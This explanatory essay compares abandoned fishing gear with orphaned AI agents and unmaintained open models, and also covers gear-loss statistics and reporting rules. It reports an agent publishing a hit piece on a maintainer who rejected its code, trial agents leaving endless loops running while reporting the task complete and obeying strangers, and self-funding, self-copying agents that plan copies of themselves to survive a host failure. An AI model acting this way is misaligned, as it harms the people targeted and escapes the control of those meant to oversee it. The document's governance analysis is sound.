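# AI agents and open models that outlive their deployers, and what abandoned fishing gear shows about governing them

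## Fishing gear, AI agents and open models without an operator

Ghost gear is fishing gear that its owner has abandoned, lost or thrown away in the water, where it often keeps catching animals. Some AI systems pose a similar problem. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act through tools, accounts or payments with little step-by-step direction, and it can keep running after the person who started it has gone. A model that its developer has put online for anyone to download can stay in use as long as somebody keeps a copy, even if the developer no longer fixes it. Governments have tried for decades to deal with ghost gear by marking it, having owners report losses, charging producers and retrieving nets from the sea. Some of that experience may apply to AI.

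Scientific American's *"Ghost Gear" Haunts the Oceans in a Growing Threat* describes a trawl net that twisted around a coral garden off Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, and damaged the reef. No one knows whose net it was or how it came loose.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's entry *Scott Shambaugh*, which lists the operator as unidentified. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and nobody had claimed responsibility for it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed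 an open-source developer* reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment". Shambaugh's own account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, adds that the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why.

So MJ Rathbun was never quite an orphaned agent, meaning one that can still act although no one is now responsible for overseeing it. Somebody could have switched it off at any time, but Shambaugh had no way to reach that person, so the distinction can't have mattered much to him. The net off Vanuatu also once had an owner, and may still have one.

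### How gear loses its owner

Official documents use the term "abandoned, lost or otherwise discarded fishing gear" (ALDFG), which covers three different events. Fishers abandon gear when they deliberately leave it in the water although they could still retrieve it, sometimes for a good reason such as the crew's safety. They lose gear when they accidentally lose control of it and cannot find it or get it back. They discard gear when they throw it overboard as rubbish.

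Fishing gear is often lost in ordinary ways. Gillnets, pots, traps and long lines are passive gear, which is left in the water to catch animals, and a rope to a float on the surface is the fisher's only connection to it. The Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries' *Ghost fishing* explains how that connection fails. Currents carry the gear into deeper water, or it slides down a slope, and the float goes under. Ropes wear through, knots come undone, or a passing ship's propeller cuts the line. The gear is then on the seabed at an unknown position, where it can snag another fisher's gear and cause another loss. According to NOAA, the US ocean agency, gillnets and pots are also the derelict gear that most commonly ghost fishes, meaning that it catches and kills animals with nobody tending it. This makes sense because gillnets and pots never needed a fisher present to catch anything.

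Fishers can abandon gear even when they know where it is. Fish aggregating devices (FADs) are floating objects that fishers set out to attract fish, often with a satellite buoy attached. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2023), a campaign group, reported that fishers deployed 96,599 drifting FADs in the western and central Pacific between 2016 and 2020, and that they abandoned 44.1 per cent of the buoys and retrieved 9.6 per cent. The buoys had transmitters, so losing track of them can't fully explain the abandonment. The group links discarding to port disposal that is expensive, hard to reach or unavailable. *Our oceans are haunted* (2021), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adds that vessels fishing illegally sometimes dump their gear when a patrol approaches or a port refuses them entry.

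Each of these routes calls for a different remedy. A fine does little to prevent losses in storms, and it gives crews a reason not to report them. FAO notes that fear of blame already stops vessels from reporting losses, and suggests a "no-blame" approach that would lift their liability. If crews dump worn-out nets because the port charges to take them, a free skip on the quay may prevent more dumping than a penalty would. The price of gear also matters, because fishers go to great lengths to recover expensive gear but have little reason to recover cheap gear. A dumped net and a lost one look alike on the seabed, so a no-blame rule generous enough to get honest losses reported will also shelter some people who dumped their nets and claimed to have lost them.

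### The main fishing rules

International law already draws this distinction. Annex V of MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, applies to all ships, including fishing vessels. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 13th session of the International Maritime Organization's Sub-Committee* (2025) explains that Annex V generally prohibits discharging garbage, including fishing gear, into the sea. Losing gear accidentally is not a breach if the crew took "all reasonable precautions" to prevent it, and a crew may also release gear to protect the ship, the people on board or the marine environment. In either case, the vessel must report the loss or release. The European Commission concedes that the ban is difficult to enforce directly, especially at sea, and that states have barely implemented the reporting duty.

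Because the rule exempts accidental loss, a net's legal status depends on how it got into the water. The crew that lost the Vanuatu net broke the rule if they cut it loose to save a disposal fee, but not if they were careful and a storm took it, and examining the net can't establish which happened.

In 2018, FAO's member states endorsed voluntary guidelines on marking fishing gear. The European Union's Fisheries Control Regulation requires fishing vessels to carry equipment for retrieving lost gear, requires the master to retrieve it, and sets rules for reporting losses. A 2019 EU directive on plastics introduced extended producer responsibility (EPR) for fishing gear, under which producers of gear containing plastic must cover the cost of collecting and treating it once it becomes waste.

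### What an agent needs in order to run

A large language model does an agent's reasoning, but on its own it only turns input into output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes two further layers of software. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model plans again. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, memory and access to services. All of this has to run on a computer, and somebody has to pay for it. To do anything outside that computer, the agent usually also needs credentials, which are keys, tokens or certificates that let it use an account or service.

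The payment is sometimes the only way to trace an agent to a person. InfoQ (2026) describes an agent whose job was to scan a range of internet addresses. It selected five large rented servers with 48 virtual processors each, then deployed the whole set-up several times. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator found out a day later, when Amazon's cloud service charged their card $6,531.30 (Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894). That operator was alive, had a card in their own name and checked the charges, but a modest monthly charge to a department's budget might go unnoticed for years.

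A running agent involves three parties. The developer trains the model or builds the agent and makes it available. The deployer puts it to work and is expected to oversee it. The host supplies the machines or, for a model, the website from which people download it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators argue responsibility should lie with the deployer and not with the model's vendor. Practitioners quoted in the paper find it hard to keep a human watching every agent, and they fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to stop them. The developer and host may see little of what an agent does, as with MJ Rathbun. This agent was an instance of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts. Its operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did.

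Whether a developer can stop an agent depends largely on where the model's weights are stored. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's machines and customers send requests over the internet. If the company retires the model or goes bankrupt, those requests fail, and an agent that relied on them stops unless its deployer has arranged a substitute. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer cannot cut off access to copies on other people's hardware.

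Even a hosted service can leave access permissions behind when it closes. In 2025, Context launched an office suite that let users have AI agents act in their other applications. An intruder got into its cloud systems in March 2026, and Context closed those systems and ended the product. According to its *Security Update* (2026), Context learned a month later that the intruder had probably also taken users' access tokens and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace of another company, Vercel. A Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and clicked "Allow All". That permission existed in Vercel's Google account, so switching off Context's servers would not by itself have cancelled it. This was not a case of an orphaned agent, because no agent acted on its own and the theft came before the shutdown.

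### Three AI cases

The most ordinary case is an agent left running inside an organisation after its owner has changed jobs or left. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. It starts on a schedule or a trigger, reads whatever is new and acts. The agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, so it cannot detect when the purpose has lapsed. The paper also cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents operating without anyone's approval, while only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting old ones down.

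The security company Arrakis found a similar pattern when it examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44 per cent had not run in 180. These idle agents still had their credentials. For about a quarter of the dormant agents, a request from outside the organisation to a web address could start them, with no check on who had sent it. "Nobody owns it", Arrakis's chief executive said of the typical unused agent. None of these numbers is strong evidence, because Arrakis sells security for agents, the survey came from a vendor of control tools, and neither counted agents whose owner had left. Some agents that had been idle for 60 days may have been scheduled to run only once a quarter.

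A much stranger case is the agent that pays for its own computing and has no reachable owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels leading to such an agent. On the lowest level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and the agent is easy to shut down. On the second, the agent holds its own money, and its expected revenue over some period at least covers the cost of model use, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts (E[R] ≥ C). It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. An agent on the third level can copy itself to new machines, and one on the fourth can also rewrite its own code and strategies as conditions change. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues described the typical agent as still dependent on resources that a human operator provides.

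Parts of the higher levels already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, which runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. These agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) concludes that no human can intervene to stop such agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the general idea that a wallet makes an agent independent, because whoever operates the models or servers can still turn them off. That objection seems right about any single machine, since an owner who cannot read the agent's keys can still cut the power. An agent could be hard to stop if other hosts would take payment without asking who is paying, and *Afterlife Delegation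 Protocol* names services that already sell the use of open-weight models on those terms.

Spore.fun does not show that any agent has outlived its owner, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the possibility. It notes that an owner may die while the agent keeps operating, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies, and asks what happens when such an agent causes harm.

The remaining case is the unmaintained model, a released model that is still available or in use but whose developer no longer fixes it, updates it or answers for it. Such a model need not be running anywhere. Its weights are a file, which harms nobody until someone loads it. Each person who loads it is a deployer, perhaps a careful one, but has no one to turn to if the model proves to have a dangerous flaw. A repaired version, if someone makes one, does not replace the copies already downloaded.

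### Comparing nets with software

The comparison with ghost gear is an analytical device, and any inference from nets to software needs its own support. Fishing gear and AI agents do seem to become ownerless in similar ways. If an employee dies or resigns and nobody else knows that the agent exists, the case is close to loss. If a company knows that an old agent is still running but doesn't think dealing with it is worth the time, the agent has been abandoned. Launching an agent with no intention of ever supervising it is closer to throwing a net overboard. A rule like MARPOL's would treat the first case leniently if the company had taken reasonable precautions, but it would be hard to decide which precautions count as reasonable.

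No one appears to have published a comparison between AI and abandoned fishing gear. The closest work is by Hu and Fangting, who compare ownerless agents to feral animals and draw on wildlife law for ideas such as penalties for abandonment, ownership for whoever captures a stray, and quarantine where eradication is impossible. Their work is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035 that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Feral animals are the better comparison for an agent that earns, copies itself and adapts, because fishing nets do none of these things. Fishing gear is the better comparison for a forgotten office agent that keeps doing the task it was given, and it also brings in manufacturers, ports, owners' marks and a treaty.

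The comparison with fishing gear is weakest for unmaintained models. A crew can deal with a net by hauling it out, but a popular model exists in an unknown number of copies, most of them held by people who want to keep them. Agents are easier to deal with than nets, because nearly all of them run on a machine whose owner can usually stop them.

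## Why they keep acting, and what makes them stop

A gillnet is a wall of fine mesh that hangs in the water and catches fish that swim into it, and a pot is a baited cage that is easier to enter than to leave. Both work unattended, so they keep catching animals after their owner has gone.

The trapped animals can then replace the bait by attracting predators and scavengers, some of which also get caught. Gilman, Musyl and colleagues (2021) call this self-baiting in *Highest risk abandoned, lost and discarded fishing gear*. The gear stops catching animals when marine organisms and debris build up on the mesh, currents roll it up, or a passing vessel tears it. Some pots also have an escape panel that rots and lets animals out.

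Trawls and purse seines mostly stop catching fish once they come loose, because a vessel has to tow a trawl through the water and a crew has to draw a purse seine closed around a school. Loose mesh may still tangle an animal, but nothing sweeps fish into it. Lost trawls do other damage, as the reef off Vanuatu shows. Gilman and colleagues ranked types of gear by how often fishers lose them, how widely they use them and how much harm the lost gear does. Bottom trawls were among the five worst, along with gillnets and fisheries that use FADs. The ranking is rough because many of the loss rates come from surveys of experts.

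### How fast catches fall

*Catches of Greenland halibut (Reinhardtius hippoglossoides) in ghost fishing gillnets* (Humborstad, Furevik and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment in which Norwegian researchers deliberately lost gillnets in the summer of 2000. They worked 70 nautical miles off mid-Norway, at depths of 537 to 677 metres. Each string had about 30 nets and was about 800 metres long. The team hauled 17 strings after one to seven days, and four more that a fishing vessel had set 45 days earlier. They sorted 6,478 Greenland halibut into seven stages, from alive and unhurt to bare bones, because a fish's condition helps show how long it has been in the net.

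The nets were still catching fish after 45 days, when they held an average of 77 live, unhurt halibut per string, about a fifth of the 378 in strings hauled after five days. The five-day strings had caught about 123 halibut a day, so Humborstad and colleagues estimated the later rate at a fifth of that, or 25 a day. Over 45 days this comes to roughly 1,130 fish, weighing 3.0 tonnes. They also estimated the catch from the freshness of the fish. The 45-day strings held 110 fish in the three freshest stages, and a fish seemed to take five days to reach the last of those stages, which gives 22 fish a day, or 990 fish weighing 2.7 tonnes in total.

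Humborstad and colleagues think the two results are close enough that they may reflect the true value. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same four strings and largely the same fish. The five-day figure also depends on a single observation that the seven-day nets did not confirm. Both results are probably too low, because they apply the low catch rate from later in the period to the whole of it, including the first week, when the nets caught several times as much.

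After 45 days the nets showed no fouling, wear or sign of collapse. Humborstad and colleagues attribute the decline to the catch itself, which fills the mesh and weighs it down. Small scavenging crustaceans and bacteria strip the dead fish, in some cases within 24 hours, and the lightened net should then rise and resume fishing. Where crabs are plentiful, they come to feed on the catch, get tangled and help drag the net down, but the whole Norwegian experiment caught only five to ten crabs.

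The experiment was too short to follow that cycle, but older studies that Humborstad and colleagues cite suggest how long it can last. Off Newfoundland, lost gillnets kept fishing efficiently for at least two years in areas with few crabs. In the Gulf of Maine, researchers inspected nets at least four years old and estimated from the nets' height, fouling and condition that they caught 15 per cent as much as working nets. Depth also matters, as nets in an Irish study fouled much less at 80 metres than at 15 to 18 metres.

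Dead animals in a pot do not always attract live ones. *Pot losses and associated implications in Barents sea snow crab fishery* (Cerbule, Larsen and Rijkure, 2025) draws on field trials in which pots without bait caught 8.3 per cent as much as baited commercial pots, with a confidence interval of 4.3 to 13.7 per cent. When the pots contained dead snow crabs, the figure was about 0.4 per cent. (The paper's wording is muddled here, but its model makes sense only on that reading.) Dead crabs seem to repel live ones until they decay, and then the pot starts catching again.

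Cerbule and colleagues modelled this over three years. A lost pot catches at the higher rate for six months, almost stops for a month and recovers over the next five, and then the cycle repeats. If fishers lose between 0.5 and 3 per cent of their pots in a season, the lost pots catch between 11.5 and nearly 70 tonnes of crab over the three years. The two catch rates come from trials at sea, but the timing, the three-year span and the loss rates are assumptions.

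Some lost gear catches little. In a Norwegian master's thesis, Loeset (2019) found animals in 41 per cent of lost gillnets but only 15 per cent of lost folding traps, and suggested that the traps are more of a litter problem than a ghost-fishing problem.

### What keeps an agent running

Like a fishing net, an agent works between its owner's visits, but unlike a net, it needs live credentials, paid computing and something to start it.

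A scheduler prompts the agent to act. OpenClaw, the framework behind MJ Rathbun, has two kinds, and neither checks whether the owner is still around. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes both, from a two-week trial in which 20 researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. A cron job starts a task at a set time, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

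The agents in the trial rarely scheduled jobs for themselves unless their owner told them to, and they kept asking for instructions. But they were careless about stopping what they had started. When a researcher asked one agent to keep watch on a file, it wrote two background scripts that looped forever, then reported that the set-up was complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages did so for about an hour before cancelling the jobs that ran the exchange, and one also created a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

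A looping script of this kind can run without a model. If the owner stopped paying for the model, the agent could no longer plan, but the script would continue until someone killed it or the machine went down.

Unlike an abandoned net, an agent spends money while it waits. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents whose only purpose was to keep themselves going. Early on, a heartbeat every five minutes woke one of them dozens of times a night. Each time, the agent just went back to sleep, but the wake-ups cost a few cents each and together used up most of its daily budget.

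### How long the money lasts

As an invented example, suppose an agent has $600 in its account, costs $20 a day to run and earns $15 a day. It loses $5 a day, so the money lasts 120 days. The agent could run for 30 days with no income, and indefinitely with an income of $20 a day or more. In general, if the daily cost c is greater than the daily income r, a balance of B lasts B / (c − r) days.

The closer the agent is to breaking even, the longer each extra dollar of daily income keeps it running. Raising its income from $15 to $16 a day adds 30 days, but raising it from $18 to $19 adds 300. Lower costs have the same effect. If cheaper computing cut the agent's costs to $15 a day, an income of $15 would be enough to break even, and nobody would have to change the agent.

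An agent's income varies from day to day, so one that only breaks even on average will eventually hit a run of bad days long enough to empty its account. To keep running indefinitely, it needs a surplus or someone willing to add money.

The OpenLife agents faced a real version of this test, also starting with $600. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, and on 9 May 2026 the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first sale came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a short book of essays that one agent had compiled from its own writing.

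Masumori and colleagues give two reasons why the agents did not earn enough to cover their costs. The agents were good at solving problems they were given but much worse at finding useful work for themselves, and they ran into phone checks, CAPTCHAs and other online barriers meant for humans. They fell short even though people helped throughout by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding software, and had removed a default instruction against pursuing self-preservation. The agents used models available in spring 2026, so the result may soon be out of date.

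Qu and colleagues, however, cite two figures that suggest an agent could cover its running costs. One developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The maker of another system reported running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. An agent with that income and those costs would make a small profit, but the figures come from different systems, and one week's earnings are weak evidence of a steady income.

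An empty account is only one of the things that stop agents in practice:

- The company that hosts the model retires it. One of the six OpenLife agents was safe from this, because it used a local open-weight model.
- A credential expires, someone cancels it, or a website suspends the account. The OpenLife agents met a growing number of login failures as their budgets fell.
- Someone turns off the machine. An owner in the *Agents of Chaos* group took an agent down in a panic over a conversation between two agents that seemed endless. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.
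- The software breaks. Cron jobs often failed in the same trial until an OpenClaw upgrade fixed them. An orphaned agent might have nobody to install the upgrade.
- The agent reaches a limit that its deployer set beforehand. Reid and colleagues recommend hard caps on an agent's total use of resources and on how fast it can act.

Several of these can happen through neglect alone, so an agent whose owner has to pay for and repair things personally is more fragile than a gillnet in deep water. An agent inside a company may be better protected, because the accounts department pays the cloud bill and the IT department updates the servers, and neither needs to know what the agent is for.

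An agent that has stopped may start again. Hu and Fangting point out that when an agent on a blockchain runs out of money, anyone can revive it with a payment, even decades later. An ordinary cloud host may eventually delete the files of a customer who does not pay, and the agent could not then restart unless someone had kept a backup.

### Self-sovereign and feral agents

An agent that earned more than it spent would still need somewhere to run. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that, without continuing human involvement, can plan and act online and can obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep operating. Only an agent on the highest of their four levels fully meets this definition.

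They argue that such agents are possible in the near term, but concede that no full example exists. They think an agent could pay for itself by doing one narrow kind of work, or by earning only some of the time. They also argue that controls by cloud companies would make these agents rarer without ruling them out, since an agent could spread across several providers and countries. That is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't indicate how many such agents there would be or how long a typical one would last.

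Qu and colleagues expect developers to start with arrangements that give them a share of the profits, such as a common wallet for all the copies of an agent. A developer with access to that wallet can also leave the agents without funds by emptying it. An agent with its own wallet is the hardest to interfere with, but it earns the developer nothing, so developers have the least commercial reason to release the agents most likely to outlive them. Somebody might still release one as an experiment or out of malice.

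Hu and Fangting use the word "feral" for an agent that keeps its abilities after losing the person responsible for it. They compare it to domestic animals that establish populations in the wild. These populations change in new directions rather than reverting to their wild ancestors, and they do harm because they are good at surviving. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States. On this view, an ownerless agent's behaviour would also drift, because nobody would notice or correct the changes, and markets and social media would favour whatever behaviour kept money coming in.

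This pressure hardly applies to a forgotten office agent, because the company pays its costs whatever the agent does. The comparison with feral cats also overlooks that an agent needs a host willing to sell it computing, while a cat can hunt without anyone's agreement. Hu and Fangting note one way in which agents are harder to remove, since a state can try to exterminate feral animals but has no equivalent means of removing an agent from a blockchain that nobody controls. Their account is speculative, and its main link to observed behaviour is Spore.fun.

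### What happened in Spore.fun

Spore.fun opened to the public in December 2024 as a survival contest among agents. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it using 17,214 social media posts by the original agent, blockchain transactions and two interviews with the developers. The agents paid for their computing with meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose price depends mostly on attention. If an agent's coins reached a total market value of $500,000, it could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If they did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to destroy itself.

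Reproduction worked as designed, with two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent remained. Its wallet held $114,072, enough to cover the invented cost of $20 a day for more than 15 years with no further income. A single burst of popularity can therefore matter more to an agent's lifespan than steady earnings.

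Traders and bots known as snipers watched the public wallets that paid for the young agents' new coins and bought up the supply immediately, leaving little for anyone else. A "hastily-written" patch spread the launches over seven candidate coins, and a later version abandoned any launch that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong describe an arms race, but the wording suggests that people wrote at least some of the defences. The agents did change in other ways. They stored messages from strangers, which influenced their later posts but also gave attackers a way to plant false memories.

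Hu and Rong observed agents that funded themselves for a time and reproduced under fixed rules. The makers were still around to give interviews. The agents rented their computing from Phala, whose team had built the experiment, so they never had to find a host with no stake in keeping them running. All the agents' income depended on people buying meme coins.

### Weights on a disk

Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and their only ongoing cost is storage. In this respect, a model that its developer has abandoned is more like a net stored in a shed than one left in the sea.

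A fishing net left in a shed will eventually rot, but a model's weights do not wear out, and a copy made ten years from now will be identical to today's. The disk may fail and the software that runs the model may become obsolete, but one surviving copy is enough for someone to start again. A model's knowledge of the world goes out of date, and people move to better or cheaper models when those appear, but some users will keep the old one because it runs on the hardware they own or because they have built a product around it. An agent configured to use that model will keep calling it until someone changes its settings.

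### Where agents and models differ from nets

These differences are inferences from the comparison, except where the evidence above supports them directly.

| | Lost net or pot | Orphaned agent | Unmaintained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs in order to act | Animals that come within reach | A trigger, a machine, usually credentials, and money | Someone to run it |
| What neglect does | Wears it out over months or years | May stop it within days, unless bills and updates are automatic | Nothing to the file itself |
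| Copies | None | Possible, but so far mainly in experiments | Exact and cheap |
| Changes in behaviour | Only as it fills, empties or decays | Possible, through memory or new instructions | None, unless someone retrains it |
| Who still wants it | Almost nobody | Perhaps the people who use its output | Often many users |

Copying can make an agent or model much harder to remove than an abandoned net. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that copy themselves and persist after an organisation believes it has shut them down. If new copies appear faster than people can find them, removing them one at a time will not be enough. There is little evidence that agents do this. The OpenLife agents devised a procedure for moving an encrypted copy elsewhere if a host failed, but Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to escape containment. Open models can spread without being able to copy themselves,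 because people copy them all the time.

An agent is harder to predict than a net because it adapts. After 45 days on the seabed, the Norwegian nets were still catching mainly the species they were made for. The OpenLife agents gave up mass posting when it drew little response and turned to more personal writing and building relationships. Strangers can also redirect an agent. One OpenLife agent accepted a credential from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender, and the agents in Shapira and colleagues' trial obeyed most requests from people who were not their owners. If an orphaned agent had the same weakness, nobody would be watching for it, and the harm the agent could do would depend more on its permissions than on its original task.

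The biggest obstacle to cleanup may be that some abandoned agents and models are still useful. Lost gear can shelter marine life, and a drifting FAD still gathers fish, but hardly anyone would object to removing an old gillnet. A forgotten agent may still be producing a weekly report that another department relies on, and an abandoned model may be running inside hundreds of products. Their users have a reason to keep them running and may be willing to pay for it, even if none would accept responsibility for what the agent or model does.

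## Counting losses and getting them reported

Usually only the crew knows that gear has gone missing, so researchers have to ask fishers how much they lose. In 2019, interviewers for *Global estimates of fishing gear lost to the ocean each year* (Richardson, Hardesty and colleagues, 2022) questioned 451 fishers at ports in Belize, Iceland, Indonesia, Morocco, New Zealand, Peru and the United States. The fishers answered from memory in five to 15 minutes.

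Fishers seldom lose a whole net, so the interviewers also asked how much they lose when part of one tears away. On average, they lost 43 per cent of a gillnet, 41 per cent of a trawl and 19 per cent of a purse seine. Across all gear types, the loss rate was 1.82 per cent, which Richardson and colleagues report as nearly 2 per cent of all fishing gear a year.

To estimate world totals, the researchers divided each boat's losses by its fishing effort (engine power multiplied by days fished), then multiplied the result by an estimate of world fishing effort in 2015. They estimated that fishing boats lose more than 25 million pots and traps and about 14 billion longline hooks a year. Some of the totals are very uncertain. The estimate for the main lines of longlines is 740,000 kilometres, with a range from 129,000 to 1.35 million. The survey also covered mostly commercial fishing, so it provides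 little information about small-scale, recreational or illegal fishing, and it did not include FADs.

### Why an earlier estimate was higher

Three years before, Richardson, Hardesty and Wilcox (2019), in *Estimates of fishing gear loss rates at a global scale*, had put yearly losses at 5.7 per cent of nets, 8.6 per cent of traps and 29 per cent of lines. They combined 68 publications from 1975 to 2017, whose loss rates ran from zero to 88 per cent. The gap between the two papers is wide for every type of gear that both cover:

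| | 2019 meta-analysis | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gillnets | 5.8% | 0.81% |
| Purse seines | 6.6% (fragments) | 1.51% |
| Trawl nets | 12% (fragments) | 3.57% |
| Longlines | 20% | 3.33% |
| Pots and traps | 19% | 0.74% |
| Pots and traps lost per boat per year | 260 | 232 |

The 2022 paper suggests that gear, navigation and weather forecasts have improved, that some fisheries now manage losses better, and that fishers may understate losses that make them look bad. The papers also counted losses differently. The meta-analysis included torn-off fragments of purse seines and trawls as losses, while the survey counted only the missing share of the net. The 29 per cent loss rate for lines is based on only eight publications and includes pole-lines, which had a 65 per cent loss rate and were left out of the survey.

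Where the studies were done probably raised the earlier estimate too. Most early studies came from North America, and later ones covered more fisheries with weak management, where losses tend to be higher. Loss rates therefore seemed to rise over time, and the 2019 paper's estimates were for 2017, at the end of that apparent rise.

The figures for pots suggest another explanation. The papers give nearly the same number of pots lost per boat each year, yet their percentages differ by a factor of about 26. The survey's percentage is the gear lost on a single trip divided by the gear used on that trip. Richardson and colleagues apply it to a whole year because a proportion has no unit. That works for the share of all pots set during the year, if a pot is counted each time a boat sets it, but not for the share of the pots a fisher owns.

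At a loss rate of 0.74 per cent per trip, a boat that carries 500 pots, makes 60 trips a year and replaces what it loses would lose 3.7 pots a trip, or 222 a year. The annual figure is close to what the fishers reported and equals 44 per cent of the 500 pots on board. This is an inference from the published method, but if it is right, "nearly 2 per cent a year" badly understates how much of their gear fishers lose.

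Officials do not always distinguish between the two papers. In November 2025, the European Commission circulated a draft proposal on marking gear that gives only the 2019 percentages, with a footnote citing both papers.

### The 640,000 tonnes

For years, campaigners, UN bodies and researchers repeated a better-known figure, that 640,000 tonnes of fishing gear enter the sea each year. Gilman and colleagues traced it to a 2009 report in which FAO and the UN Environment Programme guessed that gear made up less than 10 per cent of marine litter by volume, and cited a 1975 estimate that 6.36 million tonnes of litter enter the sea each year. Ten per cent of that is about 640,000 tonnes, but this calculation uses an upper limit on gear's share by volume as if it were an estimate of its share by weight.

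The figure of 6.36 million tonnes was also shaky. Kuczenski, Vargas Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Plastic gear loss estimates from remote observation of industrial fishing activity*, point out that it began as a simple generalisation about waste from shipping, which later writers misreported. FAO's 2009 report dates the estimate to 1997 and attributes about 5.6 million tonnes to merchant ships. That leaves only 0.8 million tonnes from everything else, and lost fishing gear would have to make up four-fifths of it. The 1975 and 2009 sources both warned that their figures were rough. Richardson, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and misperceptions around global fishing gear loss estimates*, still found people citing the figure erroneously more than a decade later.

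Kuczenski and colleagues made their own estimate using satellite and radio tracking of fishing vessels. They multiplied the catch by the fishing effort needed per tonne, the weight of plastic gear used per unit of effort, and the rate at which boats lose gear. They estimated that industrial trawlers, purse seiners and pelagic longliners lost 48,400 tonnes of plastic gear in 2018, with a 95 per cent interval of 28,400 to 99,500. This estimate leaves out gillnets, pots, small boats and any gear that crews abandoned or discarded on purpose, so it can't replace the 640,000-tonne figure. The tracking shows where boats fish but not when they lose gear, so the team relied on experts and published loss rates, including those from the 2019 meta-analysis.

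### The reporting duty

Reports from the boats would be better than any of this, and MARPOL already requires some. Regulation 10.6 of Annex V covers lost or discharged gear that poses "a significant threat to the marine environment or navigation". According to *Fishing gear reporting requirements*, a guide from Australia's maritime safety regulator, the operator must tell both the state where the vessel is registered and the coastal state where the loss occurred. FAO adds that the crew must record the loss in the ship's log or garbage record book.

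None of this information has to reach the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for MARPOL, though governments could send it summaries voluntarily. IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, wrote in *IMO aims to tighten up existing regulations on fishing gear* that no reports had been filed by the time of an IMO meeting in February 2020. Some fishers may well have reported losses to their own governments, but nobody could add those reports up.

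IMO has been trying to fix this since 2018, when it adopted an action plan on plastic litter from ships. According to AMSA's *Discussions at the IMO*, a working group's first report was due around 2021, but the pandemic delayed discussion of it until April 2022. In 2023 governments agreed that a database should record how much gear vessels lose and where, support measures to prevent losses, and track trends. They also agreed to exempt recreational boats. IMO's *Sub-Committee on Pollution Prevention and Response (PPR 12)* (2025) records agreement on the broad kinds of data to collect (the ship, the time and position of the loss, and the gear) but leaves the specifics to future proposals.

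The database was still unfinished by the middle of 2026. The new action plan in IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) commits governments only to "consider" sending loss data to IMO, and calls for a circular reminding them to collect the data from their own vessels. Australia proposed that countries start reporting voluntarily, and the committee passed the idea to its sub-committee for further consideration.

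The 2018 plan also covered lost shipping containers, and work on reporting those has gone much further. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* (2026) lists mandatory reporting of lost containers among the rules that took effect that day. One likely reason is that containers are easier to account for. A ship has a list of the containers on board, and somebody is waiting for each one at its destination.

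### Why fishers stay silent

Fear of blame, which FAO has noted, only partly explains why skippers don't always report lost gear. The wording of regulation 10.6 also makes it easy not to report, because "significant threat" is open to interpretation. A skipper can reasonably decide that one missing pot isn't significant enough to report, even though such losses add up to millions of pots a year.

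Reporting lost gear can also have drawbacks for the fisher. AMSA lists duplicate paperwork and the protection of commercial information among the questions still open at IMO. The position of a lost net shows where a boat was fishing, which its owner may not want competitors to know. The fisher gets little in return unless someone uses the report to find the gear. The European Commission argues in its proposal that mandatory marking would create an incentive to report, presumably because owners have less reason to stay silent when officials can identify them anyway.

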